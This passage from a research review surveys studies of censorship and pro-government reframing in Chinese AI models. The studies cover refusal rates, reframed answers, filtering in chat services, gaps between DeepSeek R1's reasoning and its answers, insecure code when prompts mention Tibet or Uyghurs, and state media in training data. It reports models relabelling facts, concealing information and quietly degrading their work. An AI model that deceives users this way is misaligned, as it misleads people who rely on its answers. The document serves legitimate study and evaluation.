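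This is good evidence against an engineering explanation. A company short of money, computing power or expertise would probably build a model that is worse in every area. Weak engineering is also unlikely to explain DeepSeek's high rate of inaccurate answers, since DeepSeek was the newest and most capable of the four Chinese models.

Market demand is harder to rule out as an explanation. Pan and Xu reason that if Chinese customers just wanted a different kind of chatbot, the difference would show on mild questions too. But a company might expect its customers to dislike arguments about Taiwan and not mind questions about traffic regulations. Its chatbot's refusals would then cluster on the same subjects that a legal ban would cover.

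The same problem affects the training-data explanation, because decades of censorship have removed Chinese text on sensitive subjects. Pan and Xu used the English questions to address this. English text on those subjects is plentiful, so a model that refused because of gaps in Chinese text should refuse much less in English. The models did refuse less in English, but the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the difference between the Chinese and American groups. The refusals are also evidence against missing data as the main cause, because a model that knows little about a person is more likely to invent a biography than to refuse.

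Pan and Xu also tested a version of ChatGLM from before the Interim Measures took effect, and it refused far less often than the three Chinese models released afterwards. American models changed little between the two periods. The Measures may therefore have increased refusals, but this is only one earlier model, and it was developed in a university setting, which might explain its openness just as well.

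For these reasons Pan and Xu claim only that regulation "may be an important factor". They observed finished models at particular moments, and no experiment assigned some companies to Chinese law and others to American law. They also kept the wording of each question fixed, although a model might respond differently if a question called Ai Weiwei "the artist" rather than "the pro-democracy activist".

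Companies building models in China made very different choices, and their models' refusal rates range from 10 to 60 per cent. This variation is consistent with China's loosely worded rules, but it makes a model's origin a poor guide to how much it will withhold.

Other groups have found similar behaviour with simpler methods. In *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders describes asking three leading Chinese chatbots about the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo and getting no information from any of them. One replied that it could not answer for the time being and suggested changing the subject.

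### From refusal to reframing

Pan and Xu mainly measure whether a model refuses to answer and whether its answer contains the key facts. These measures can miss biased value judgments. For example, an answer that calls Gao Yu a journalist and adds that the police were right to arrest her would pass both tests.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied answers of this kind in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. Vision-language models accept pictures as well as text. The researchers collected 200 images on subjects such as Xinjiang, Hong Kong and the Tiananmen protests, and listed the facts a faithful answer about each should convey. They tested seven small Chinese models and two others, Mistral's Pixtral and Meta's Llama 3.2, in Chinese and English. For 52 of the subjects, they also asked about the person or event by name, without a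 picture. They also tested altered versions of some images, and collected 21,708 responses in total.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored every response, and GPT-5.5 scored them all again as a check. They recorded refusal and reframing separately. A response counted as reframed if it advanced the Chinese government's account of the subject over the documented one, even if it also included facts. One model described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a military parade that conveyed "grandeur and national pride". Another relabelled a detention facility as a vocational training centre.

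Yang and colleagues repeated the double comparison, measuring reframing instead of refusal. On sensitive images, Chinese models reframed 18.4 per cent of the time and the other two models 5.9 per cent, a gap of 12.5 percentage points. On milder images the rates were 3.5 and 0.4 per cent, a gap of 3.2 points. The difference between those gaps, $D$ in the formula above, is 9.3 points. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the difference falls to 4.7 points and is no longer statistically significant.

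The most striking result comes from four successive releases in Alibaba's Qwen series.

| Model | Refused | Reframed | Median length, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% | 203 characters |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 328 characters |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% | 893 characters |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% | 806 characters |

Each Qwen model gave 2,412 responses. The oldest refused about 217 times and reframed about 116 times, and the newest refused about 111 times and reframed about 796 times. Assuming no overlap, the total of refused and reframed responses rose from about 333 to 907, but a count of refusals alone would suggest that censorship had roughly halved. Yang and colleagues tested a keyword-based refusal detector, which caught 73 per cent of explicit refusals but only 4.6 per cent of reframed answers. If it performed on Qwen as it did overall,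 it would flag about 164 of the oldest model's responses and 118 of the newest's, a fall of more than a quarter.

Adding cruder checks helps only a little, since three detectors together, based on wording and length, still missed 83.5 per cent of the reframed answers. The most common technique was to replace the sensitive description with a harmless one, as with the military parade, which leaves nothing for a keyword search to find. A general accuracy test doesn't isolate reframed answers either, because 84.7 per cent of all responses left out or got wrong at least one expected fact, and most of those failures were ordinary omissions. Among the reframed answers that failed, 57 per cent fabricated or relabelled facts, compared with 13 per cent of the other failures.

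When a model stops refusing, users also lose the warning that an answer exists elsewhere. Pan and Xu make the related point that people who already know about Tiananmen tend to ask in order to test the system and learn little from its answer, while those who want to learn the history cannot tell what is missing.

The evidence for a shift within the Qwen series is only suggestive. Four releases can come in 24 possible orders, so even a rise with every new release has a two-sided probability of 2 in 24, or 0.083, of occurring by chance. Yang and colleagues report this value, which is the lowest that four releases can give. The models also differ in size, and the newest has a different architecture. Longer answers may account for part of the rise because they leave more room for official phrases, although reframing kept rising between the last two releases while answers became slightly shorter.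 Newer models may also be better at recognizing what a picture shows, and a model must recognize a protest before it can either describe it honestly or explain it away.

Recognising the subject seems to matter. When the researchers reduced a picture of the 1989 hunger strike to a silhouette, the models still reframed it in 9 of 54 trials, but they never reframed silhouettes of a cat and a child. When the text named a subject, the models reframed it in 36.5 per cent of responses and refused in 25 per cent. When they saw a picture of the same subject without its name, reframing fell to 9.8 per cent. Most of the slant therefore appears to come from the language side of these models.

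People agree less often about reframing than about refusal. When three human experts labelled 200 responses, their agreement was 0.97 for refusal and 0.39 for reframing, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The human majority agreed with 86 per cent of Claude's reframing labels, but Claude identified only 44 per cent of the responses the majority labelled as reframed. If those figures hold for the full set, the true rate of reframing is roughly double the reported one. The gap between Chinese models and the other two also depends on the judge. Chinese models reframed 3.2 times as often by Claude's scoring, but 1.6 times as often by GPT-5.5's scoring and by the human majority. With just two non-Chinese models, the overall difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant.

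The study isn't a fully independent replication, because Pan's work inspired it and she commented on a draft. But it extends the pattern to different models, a different kind of input and a different measure. It also matches Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI powered censorship system* (2025), which cites Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, as finding signs of tighter censorship in newer Chinese models.

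### The effect of asking in Chinese

Pan and Xu found that the language of the question mattered much less than the origin of the model. Yang and colleagues' results weaken that part of their argument, because language mattered at least as much as origin for reframing. The reframing rate was 16 per cent in Chinese and 5.9 per cent in English, and it was higher in Chinese for all nine models. Even for the two non-Chinese models, which no Chinese regulator had approved, the rate was 6.4 per cent in Chinese and 1.6 per cent in English. Refusals were slightly less common in Chinese, so a study of refusals alone would have missed the effect.

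This makes training data a more plausible explanation for reframing than for refusal. Chinese text contains more of the government's account, and a model may draw on it when asked a question in Chinese. But post-training can also differ by language, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that comparing languages within one model cannot separate the two causes.

The US government has also found a stronger bias in Chinese than in other languages. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests foreign models for the Department of Commerce, evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, in November 2025. It measured how often the model's answers agreed with a list of Communist Party talking points. The model agreed with about 26 per cent of them in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. This measures reframing more than censorship,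 which is CAISI's term for it, because a model that refused every question would presumably agree with no talking points and score as uncensored.

CAISI had tested three DeepSeek models two months earlier. They repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives as the American models did, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The ratio is large partly because the American rates were low. DeepSeek V3.1, one of the three, repeated such narratives in 5 per cent of its answers in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI enlarged its set of questions before it tested Kimi, so the DeepSeek and Kimi scores are not comparable.

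The US government has an interest in the outcome. Announcing the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described them as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and promised to ensure continued US leadership. That doesn't make the measurements wrong, and the language gap in them agrees with Yang and colleagues' results. But CAISI wrote the list of narratives and tested only for Beijing's talking points, so the results don't show whether American models repeat Washington's. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro reported the model's capabilities and costs but included no score for political content.

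By contrast, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* found that some Chinese models did better in Chinese than in English. Its author, Ju-Chun Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, put ten questions about Taiwan to 17 models in both languages. DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese and one in English. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 2.5 each passed one more in Chinese than in English. Ko suggests that Chinese developers may have tuned their models to spread propaganda to English speakers, but acknowledges that this is speculative.

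The numbers are too small to support that. Two of the three gaps are a single question each, and another Chinese model, MiniMax M2, did slightly better in English. DeepSeek's gap is the only one that Ko reports as statistically significant, and it comes from four questions that the model passed in Chinese and failed in English. Ko's test gives a probability of 0.046, but it uses an approximation that is unreliable with so few cases. The exact value is 0.125, the same as the chance of four coin tosses all landing the same way. Ko also states that 15 of the 17 models were inconsistent between languages, but his results show a difference in score for only 12.

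His Chinese questions used the traditional characters common in Taiwan, whereas Pan and Xu used the simplified characters of mainland China. A model may have learned to associate traditional characters with Taiwanese readers and adapt its answers to them. This could explain a difference from the other studies without any plan to influence foreigners.

Ko's standard is also more demanding than a test of factual accuracy. An answer passes only if it acknowledges the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name, and avoids certain phrases, so an answer that described both governments' claims without endorsing either could fail. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Max scored zero in both languages, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini had perfect scores. France's Mistral Large 3 passed only four questions in Chinese and three in English, fewer than MiniMax M2. The benchmark is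 useful for finding models that recite Beijing's position, but intermediate scores are hard to interpret.

### Answers about other countries

Most questions in the studies so far were about China. In April 2026, CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. The questions ranged from food and geography to elections, human rights and each country's view of the war in Ukraine. Claude scored every answer from 0 to 3 according to how far material about China had displaced material about the country in question. A score of 2 meant substantial displacement, and 3 meant that the answer barely mentioned the country and resembled official Chinese rhetoric.

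Some answers were strange. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with a sentence about Australia and then praised China's commitment to peaceful development under the leadership of the Communist Party. In the English run, excluding Taiwan, 551 of 5,760 answers (a little under 10 per cent) scored 2 or 3. Answers about cuisine, geography and education were rarely problematic, but 69 per cent of Kimi's answers about political opposition were, as were 19 per cent of DeepSeek's. The subject of the question mattered far more than whether the country was friendly or hostile to China.

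Asking in Mandarin made the problem much worse for three of the four models. The figures below are the share of answers scoring 2 or 3 on the ten most sensitive topics.

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |

All four models reacted to Taiwan even on harmless subjects. Of their 160 answers about it, 81 per cent scored 2 or 3. Qwen was the steadiest model on other countries, but 97.5 per cent of its answers about Taiwan scored 2 or 3. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, it began by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

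CEIAS attributes the spillover to China's content rules. A model trained to give approved answers about human rights in China may plausibly learn to associate those answers with the words "human rights" and give them about Estonia too. No rule requires this, and it makes the product worse, so it looks more like a side effect of training than a policy. But the rules alone cannot explain how much spillover a model has, because all four companies operate under the same rules, and in English GLM-5 showed the problem about a fifth as often as Kimi did.

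The study has several weaknesses. It included no models from outside China, so it lacks the comparison at the centre of Pan and Xu's design. That matters little when a model answers a question about Australia by praising the Communist Party's leadership, since an American model is unlikely to do so unprompted. It matters more in borderline cases. CEIAS ran each question only once per language and used Claude as its scorer, without a panel of blinded human judges. It also reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosting companies, some of which may add system prompts or serve modified versions. The results describe what an OpenRouter customer would have seen that month, and CEIAS warns that the same models might behave differently elsewhere.

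CEIAS, a policy institute that studies Asia, ran its experiment in response to a report from Estonia's foreign intelligence service that called DeepSeek's answers a threat. Neither organization is neutral, but the test is simple enough for others to repeat.

### Political words and the quality of code

Political training may also affect nonpolitical work. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes an experiment with DeepSeek's R1, which CrowdStrike ran from the open weights to avoid interference from outside filters. CrowdStrike sells cybersecurity products and gains from warnings about insecure software, but it published its method in some detail.

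Its researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and 121 versions of a system prompt. The plainest version told the model it was a helpful assistant that writes code. Others added a client, a place or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". None of the additions was relevant to the task. The researchers ran each combination five times, for 30,250 responses per model, and another language model graded the code for security flaws. On a sample of 85 responses, this grader and a human agreed 91 per cent of the time about which code was vulnerable.

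Without the additions, 19 per cent of R1's code was vulnerable. The rate rose to 27.2 per cent when the system prompt said the work was for an industrial control system in Tibet. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43 per cent in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50 per cent. Most of the code still had no serious flaws.

That example is probably one of the largest effects among 120 altered prompts, and the largest of many results tends to overstate the true effect. Each version of the prompt produced 250 responses, so 27.2 per cent means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with the 47 or 48 expected from the baseline. If the baseline also comes from 250 responses, chance alone could produce a gap this large once or twice in 120 comparisons. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the banned spiritual movement Falun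 Gong. A pattern across several related subjects is stronger evidence than one high figure, but CrowdStrike does not mention correcting for the number of comparisons.

In a follow-up test, researchers asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur group. It produced a working site with a sign-up form, but anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in. Repeated attempts always had severe flaws. When the researchers asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much less serious.

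R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, whereas Western models almost always complied. A count of refusals would include those cases but miss the insecure websites. A test for official narratives would also miss the websites, because their code contains no political statement.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to sabotage anyone. It suggests that political training taught R1 to associate certain groups with something bad, which lowers the quality of its work for them. Researchers have seen a similar effect, "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in other areas. CrowdStrike acknowledges that its explanation is a guess. Testing it would require comparing versions of the model with and without the political training.

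CrowdStrike also found largely the same patterns, often more extreme, in a smaller version of R1 that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on the full model's answers. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which counters foreign influence campaigns, describes tests in which developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official viewpoint from them. A product that carries a Swedish company's name, or is built on an American model, could therefore still give answers shaped by a Chinese developer's training.

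## Where live chat services block or change answers

A test through an API covers the model and any filter its host attaches to that API, but not the chat product's system prompt, search tool or extra filters. It can therefore record a full answer that the chat product would have cut off. Most comparisons so far used APIs or downloaded weights, so they are a poor guide to what chat users see.

Results can differ even between two APIs for the same model. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) tested 20 models on questions about company annual reports. Moonshot AI's own API rejected 20 of the questions to Kimi K2.6 as "high risk", but the model answered all 20 when identical requests reached Moonshot through an intermediary. Some of the rejected questions had an obvious political trigger, such as a line in Ralph Lauren's report about protests in Hong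 Kong disrupting its business. Six concerned Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive. Such refusals were rare, but a study that doesn't report how it accessed a model may overstate how freely the model answers other customers.

Errors can also distort a comparison. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that several Qwen models returned too many errors through their API to be usable, which is consistent with a filter. If a researcher drops such models, Chinese services will look more open than they are.

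### Observing five services from the browser

Between 9 and 16 March 2025, Ablove and colleagues tested the web versions of five chat services: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek (running its V3 model), ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. All had web search available. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 questions likely to trigger censorship, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They asked each service all 240 versions five times, for a total of 1,200 tests per service.

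A program typed each question into a new conversation, at roughly human speed, and saved what the page displayed. The researchers also decrypted the traffic between their own browser and the company's server. Chat services send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it, so the traffic includes text that the page later removes. It can also include a label showing whether the answer was blocked. DeepSeek, for example, ends normal answers with the code "stop" and blocked ones with "content_filter".

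Users often can't tell from the screen alone whether the service blocked a question or the model refused to answer it. When DeepSeek blocks a question, it shows a plain apology with no warning, which looks just like a refusal written by the model. Doubao's blocks also look like ordinary replies, although a brief pop-up suggests changing the subject. Qwen, by contrast, displays a "content security warning".

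### Blocks on questions, searches and answers

All five services blocked some questions before the model wrote anything, and some answers while it was writing or after it had finished. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi also stopped some requests after a web search returned results but before the model began to answer. Baidu-Chat sometimes stopped the search itself.

The table counts a question as blocked if the service blocked it in at least one of the five tests.

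| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified (of 80) | Traditional (of 80) | All 240 | Most common type of block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 (78%) | Answer (79% of blocks) |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 (49%) | Answer (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 (37%) | Answer (62%) |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 (26%) | Question (74%) |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 (6%) | Question (89%) |

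One sentence in the paper says that 143 of DeepSeek's 230 blocks applied to questions, but the paper also gives the share that applied to answers as 62.2 per cent, which is 143 of 230.

The language of the question made little difference to the totals, except at Qwen, but it did affect which questions a service blocked. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked some questions before giving any answer. For each service, these were exactly the same questions in both Chinese scripts but a largely different set in English. Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty when asked in English, but usually answered them when asked in Chinese. Separate lists of forbidden terms for each language could produce this pattern, though the researchers could not see any such lists.

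When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question, it did so in all five tests. All four blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both Chinese scripts. The services blocked answers less consistently. Of 349 questions whose answers a service blocked at least once, only 29 had their answers blocked all five times. A filter that reads the text would likely behave this way, because the question stays the same and the model writes a new answer each time. DeepSeek's filter let through the question "Who is the leader of China?" but usually removed the answer, which tends to include Xi Jinping's name.

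Asking each question only once would therefore miss many blocks. If a service blocks the answer to a question 40 per cent of the time, a single test has a 60 per cent chance of missing the block, while the chance that five tests all miss it is about 8 per cent.

DeepSeek was much more likely to block an answer after using its search tool. Excluding blocked questions, it answered 22 per cent of the time when it completed a search and 88 per cent when it did not search. The search results may have put more sensitive facts into the answers. But DeepSeek chose when to search, and it may have searched more often on current political subjects.

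These figures don't show how often the services block answers in ordinary use, because the experts chose questions to provoke blocks. A low figure also doesn't show that a service answers freely. Doubao blocked very little, but a filter has little to block when the model already gives approved answers, and Ablove and colleagues did not systematically score the answers that got through.

In their conference slides, Ablove and colleagues say they accessed the services from the United States. Extra tests in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan found the same kinds of blocking. The filters therefore affect users abroad, even though China's rules apply only in the mainland. The study reports no tests from inside mainland China, where the services might behave differently. Its data are from early 2025, and the companies were already changing their products; Baidu-Chat, for instance, began to offer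 DeepSeek's models.

### Answers that arrived but stayed off the screen

When a service blocked an answer, its server had often already sent most of the text to the user's computer. Qwen's server sent a complete reply naming Xi Jinping as China's leader, but the page displayed only an error message. Another blocked answer, about mass surveillance in China, had already described the monitoring of Muslim communities in Xinjiang and cited Human Rights Watch. DeepSeek's and Qwen's blocked answers were on average nearly as long as their normal ones, while Kimi's were shorter. Baidu-Chat sent the whole answer and displayed only part of it, sometimes just a word or two.

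In these cases the restriction must come after the model, because the model had already written text that the user never saw. Without that filter, the same model would presumably have given the user an answer. When a service blocks the question instead, the traffic contains no answer, and nobody outside the company can tell what the model would have written.

When a service blocks an answer after a search, the list of pages it found can still be examined because the browser has already received it. Kimi returned an average of 27 links per question and Qwen about 5. The lists included Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, which China's Great Firewall blocks, so the search tools could reach foreign sources. Baidu-Chat and Doubao favoured their owners' sites. Baidu's own site supplied 45 per cent of Baidu-Chat's results, and ByteDance's news platform Toutiao supplied 22 per cent of Doubao's. A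 commercial preference like this could slant an answer even without a political filter.

The hidden text was sometimes no franker than the text on screen. When asked about the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's violent political campaign of 1966 to 1976, Baidu-Chat displayed one sentence about China's transformation into a modern industrial civilization. The rest of the answer, visible only in the traffic, mentioned Mao's consolidation of power but none of the deaths or persecution. Without the filter, the user would have seen a longer answer with much the same slant.

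### Restrictions in the filter and in the model

Ablove and colleagues also found refusals that the models themselves had written, which arrived as complete, normal answers with no blocking signal. DeepSeek produced 36, Doubao 11, Kimi 8 and Qwen 2. DeepSeek's refusals all used the same stock apology, word for word, that Naseh and colleagues got from R1. R1 gives that apology even when it runs on a private machine, so the apology comes from training.

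DeepSeek's service produced 230 filter blocks and 36 refusals by the model, so the filter accounted for about 86 per cent of the total. At Kimi, the share was 98 per cent. These shares probably overstate the filter's role, because a model cannot refuse a question that the filter has already stopped. They also exclude answers that reframe events. In one of five tests in Simplified Chinese, Qwen described the removal of the former foreign minister Qin Gang as a normal personnel change. In the other four, it mentioned reports of an extramarital affair. Traffic analysis would record all five as successful answers.

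Without its maker's filter, DeepSeek's V3 model may reframe more often than it refuses. Naseh and colleagues ran V3 through Microsoft's cloud service on the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. V3 refused 48 of them and gave a stock answer favourable to China to 1,296, or 12.9 per cent. The chat study used different questions, so subtracting one rate from the other would not give the filter's effect. Users of DeepSeek's website were exposed to both the filter and the model's own reframing, but only the filter left a signal in the traffic.

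### DeepSeek's reasoning and its answers

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, a June 2025 paper, examined cases where DeepSeek's R1 gives an answer but omits the subject of the question. It checked whether R1's final answer left out content that appeared in its written reasoning. The tests used DeepSeek's API, so the results do not cover the chat app.

They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, a news organization that archives articles deleted from the Chinese internet. For each topic, they asked R1 in Chinese to comment on "this social issue in China". For comparison, they made the same request, without "in China", for 20 topics unrelated to China, such as global warming and the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

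They counted two outcomes as suppression. In a hard refusal, the API returned an error or a blank, with no reasoning or answer. In "semantic divergence", the reasoning addressed the topic but the answer contained none of its keywords. To find the latter, they gave each response a relevance score:

$$\text{relevance}=\frac{\text{topic keywords in the answer}}{\text{topic keywords in the reasoning}}\times 100$$

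If the reasoning contains four of the topic's keywords and the answer contains one, the score is 25. A score of zero counts as suppression.

R1 gave a hard refusal on 12 topics (1.9 per cent) and scored zero for relevance on 72 (11.1 per cent). Suppression was most common on the legal system, politics and history, and the researchers found none on technology or the environment. They also found none among the 20 comparison topics, but this is only weak evidence that R1 treated those topics differently. Even if it scored zero just as often on them, a sample of 20 would contain no zero scores about 9 per cent of the time. Relevance scores as a whole were significantly lower on the sensitive topics, which is stronger evidence of a difference.

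The keyword measure is crude and can err in both directions. An answer that discusses the topic in other words can score zero, while propaganda that repeats the topic's name passes. The keywords also come from the question, so reasoning that merely restates it contains them. A zero score is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that R1 knew something and withheld it.

The researchers also tried to identify what R1 had left out by giving its reasoning to DeepSeek's V3 and treating V3's output as the answer R1 should have given. Words such as "transparency", "objective" and "data" often appeared in V3's version but not in R1's. The researchers interpret this as suppression of facts and accountability. But "comment", "suggestion" and "improve" were also among the most common missing words, and V3 might have used them because it treated the reasoning as a draft to review. V3 is also a poor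 neutral standard because it has its own restrictions.

### What the gap can show

When R1's reasoning discusses a protest and its answer doesn't, the answer has left out information, which matters especially if an app displays only the answer. This omission doesn't show how R1 arrived at the answer, since written reasoning can leave out what actually influenced a model. It also doesn't show whether the model's training or separate software changed the answer. The researchers note that DeepSeek doesn't specify in its technical report whether any filter operates between the reasoning and the answer.

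A close match between R1's reasoning and its answer does not prove that the answer is candid. On historical subjects, where suppression was common, R1's answers still closely resembled the ones V3 wrote from R1's reasoning. The researchers suggest that the reasoning may already have strayed from the question, in which case comparing it with the answer would not reveal the suppression.

Naseh and colleagues report a much higher rate of censorship for the same model. They wrote 30 questions for each of 96 sensitive categories, also derived from China Digital Times, and R1 censored more than 90 per cent of the questions in 86 of them. They counted a response as censored when R1 skipped its reasoning and gave a refusal or a stock passage favourable to China. Comparing reasoning with answers cannot detect such cases, because there is no reasoning to compare. But the different definitions of censorship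 don't explain the whole gap, because the June audit found on-topic reasoning for every topic that did not get a hard refusal. R1 evidently responded differently in the two studies, perhaps because one asked direct questions and the other asked for comments on a named issue.

### Later DeepSeek versions

DeepSeek's filter seems to have stayed in place after R1. Spörer found that R1, V3.1 and V3.2 all refused the same five questions through DeepSeek's own API. The questions were about the annual report of Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned liquor company, and the report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. The API returned the error "Content Exists Risk", as it had in the June audit. Three models with different weights are unlikely to refuse the same five questions independently, so a shared filter is the better explanation.

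Later DeepSeek models have continued to reframe answers. R1-0528, an updated R1 from May 2025, agreed with about 26 per cent of the Communist Party talking points in CAISI's test when questioned in Chinese, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. In July 2026, Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reported tests of DeepSeek V4 Flash by the AI company CTGT. The model either refused sensitive questions or gave answers more favourable to China, and it claimed there was no evidence that detention camps for Uyghurs had existed. These tests did not compare the models' reasoning with their answers, so they do not show whether later versions mention a subject in their reasoning but omit it from their answers as often as R1 did.

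## State-controlled media in the training data

Several models from OpenAI and Anthropic describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English, even though no Chinese regulator approves them. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and five colleagues attribute the difference to the text the models were trained on. They present six studies and concede that each has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best fits all six.

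### State scripts on the open web

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training collections, so the first study examined a public one called CulturaX. It contains about 189 million Chinese-language documents, selected and cleaned up from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that many developers draw on. The researchers searched these documents for text from about 531,000 articles printed in party and commercial newspapers from 2012 to 2022, which earlier research had identified as following government scripts. They also searched for text from about 199,000 articles on Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought".

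They counted two documents as a match if the overlap between their five-word sequences scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two pages with 100 different five-word sequences each would need 20 in common. Two research assistants checked pairs just above this cut-off. One judged that 86 per cent of the pairs involved copying, either between the two documents or from a shared source, and the other judged that 95 per cent did.

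About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.3 to 24 per cent depending on the keyword, while among pages about football and the weather it was close to the overall rate. Waight and colleagues note that 1.64 per cent is 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. That comparison inflates the ratio, because it counts copied text found on any site but only those Wikipedia documents that come from Wikipedia itself. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12.

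Many of the matching pages are jumbles of unrelated content that include a passage of standard official language, and most are not reprints of propaganda articles. Only 12 per cent came from a site on the researchers' lists of Chinese government and news sites, which may be incomplete. A developer that dropped every listed site would keep almost nine in ten of the matching documents. The ten sites with the most matches include those of a biotechnology company and a machinery manufacturer, and one for reading fiction.

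### Phrases that commercial models complete

Developers could easily have used CulturaX, but its contents don't show what OpenAI or Anthropic used. In the second study, Waight and colleagues looked for traces of state text in these companies' models. Language models can reproduce small parts of their training data word for word, especially parts that occur often. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave five models the first ten words of each phrase and compared the continuation with the real ending.

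The researchers counted a continuation as memorized if it was nearly identical to the real ending. They measured the difference as the number of edits (characters changed, added or deleted) needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. This had to be below 0.4, which allows at most seven edits in a 20-character ending. By this standard, the models had memorized between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary web phrases. A cut-off of 0.2 roughly halved the figures.

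The researchers tested whether slogans are just easy to guess by counting the different endings each opening had in a sample of CulturaX. Only 6 per cent of the state openings had a single observed ending, compared with 44 per cent of the ordinary ones, so the state phrases should have been harder to complete.

The test can't establish that a model trained on a particular article, since the model may have learned the phrase from close variants elsewhere. This matters little for the argument about influence, because a slogan that has spread to a machinery company's website still uses the government's wording.

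### Training a model on state news

A model could memorize official slogans without giving more favourable answers. Testing for an effect on answers requires changing only the training data, which outsiders can't do with a commercial model. The third study used Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese text.

The researchers continued pretraining the model separately on each of three collections: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media, and general Chinese web text without the state-coordinated material. The two news collections had the same mix of topics, years and article lengths, so a difference in their effects would not simply reflect what the articles were about. Each run used up to 64,000 training examples, and the researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400. They then post-trained each copy on the same set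 of about 6,700 instructions, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions.

They asked every copy 144 political questions about China and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of the base model, which had received the same post-training but no extra Chinese text. The win rate over the base model is

$$\text{win rate}=\frac{\text{questions on which the further-trained model's answer is more favourable}}{\text{all questions compared}}$$

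where "favourable" means favourable to China's government. Suppose GPT-4o picks the further-trained model's answer on 115 of the 144 questions. The win rate is 115/144, or about 0.80. If the extra training had made no difference, GPT-4o would pick each model about equally often, for a win rate near 0.5. The measure records how often one answer is more favourable, not by how much, so a rate of 0.8 could come from many small changes in tone or from a complete reversal of position.

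After only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the win rate for questions in Chinese was almost 0.8. With 144 questions, the margin of error is about 6 or 7 percentage points. All three collections made the model more favourable, but scripted news had the strongest effect. When GPT-4o rated each answer separately, scripted news again scored highest. The table paraphrases the answers to one question after 64,000 examples.

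| Extra training text | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| General Chinese web text | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, it is a hybrid that separates party and government |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy |

The differences between models were less clear in other answers. When asked whether China's local elections are fair, even the base model answered that they were to a certain extent. The version trained on general web text described them as fair and China as having a multi-party system. The version trained on unscripted news also described them as fair, but then listed several ways they are not.

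The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread to other languages roughly according to how much of its writing system they share. It spread most to Traditional Chinese and Japanese, and less to Korean. English answers also shifted. This matters for the later studies because a model trained on Chinese state media should therefore answer differently depending on the language of the question.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect in a commercial model. The new text came last, and models are more influenced by what they saw recently, as the researchers also caution in their article for Good Authority. All the added text came from one kind of source, whereas fewer than 2% of Chinese documents in CulturaX matched state media. The effect also shrank when the researchers used Chinese translations of the post-training instructions, which suggests that developers who post-train in many languages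 may weaken it unintentionally. However, the main result also appeared in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

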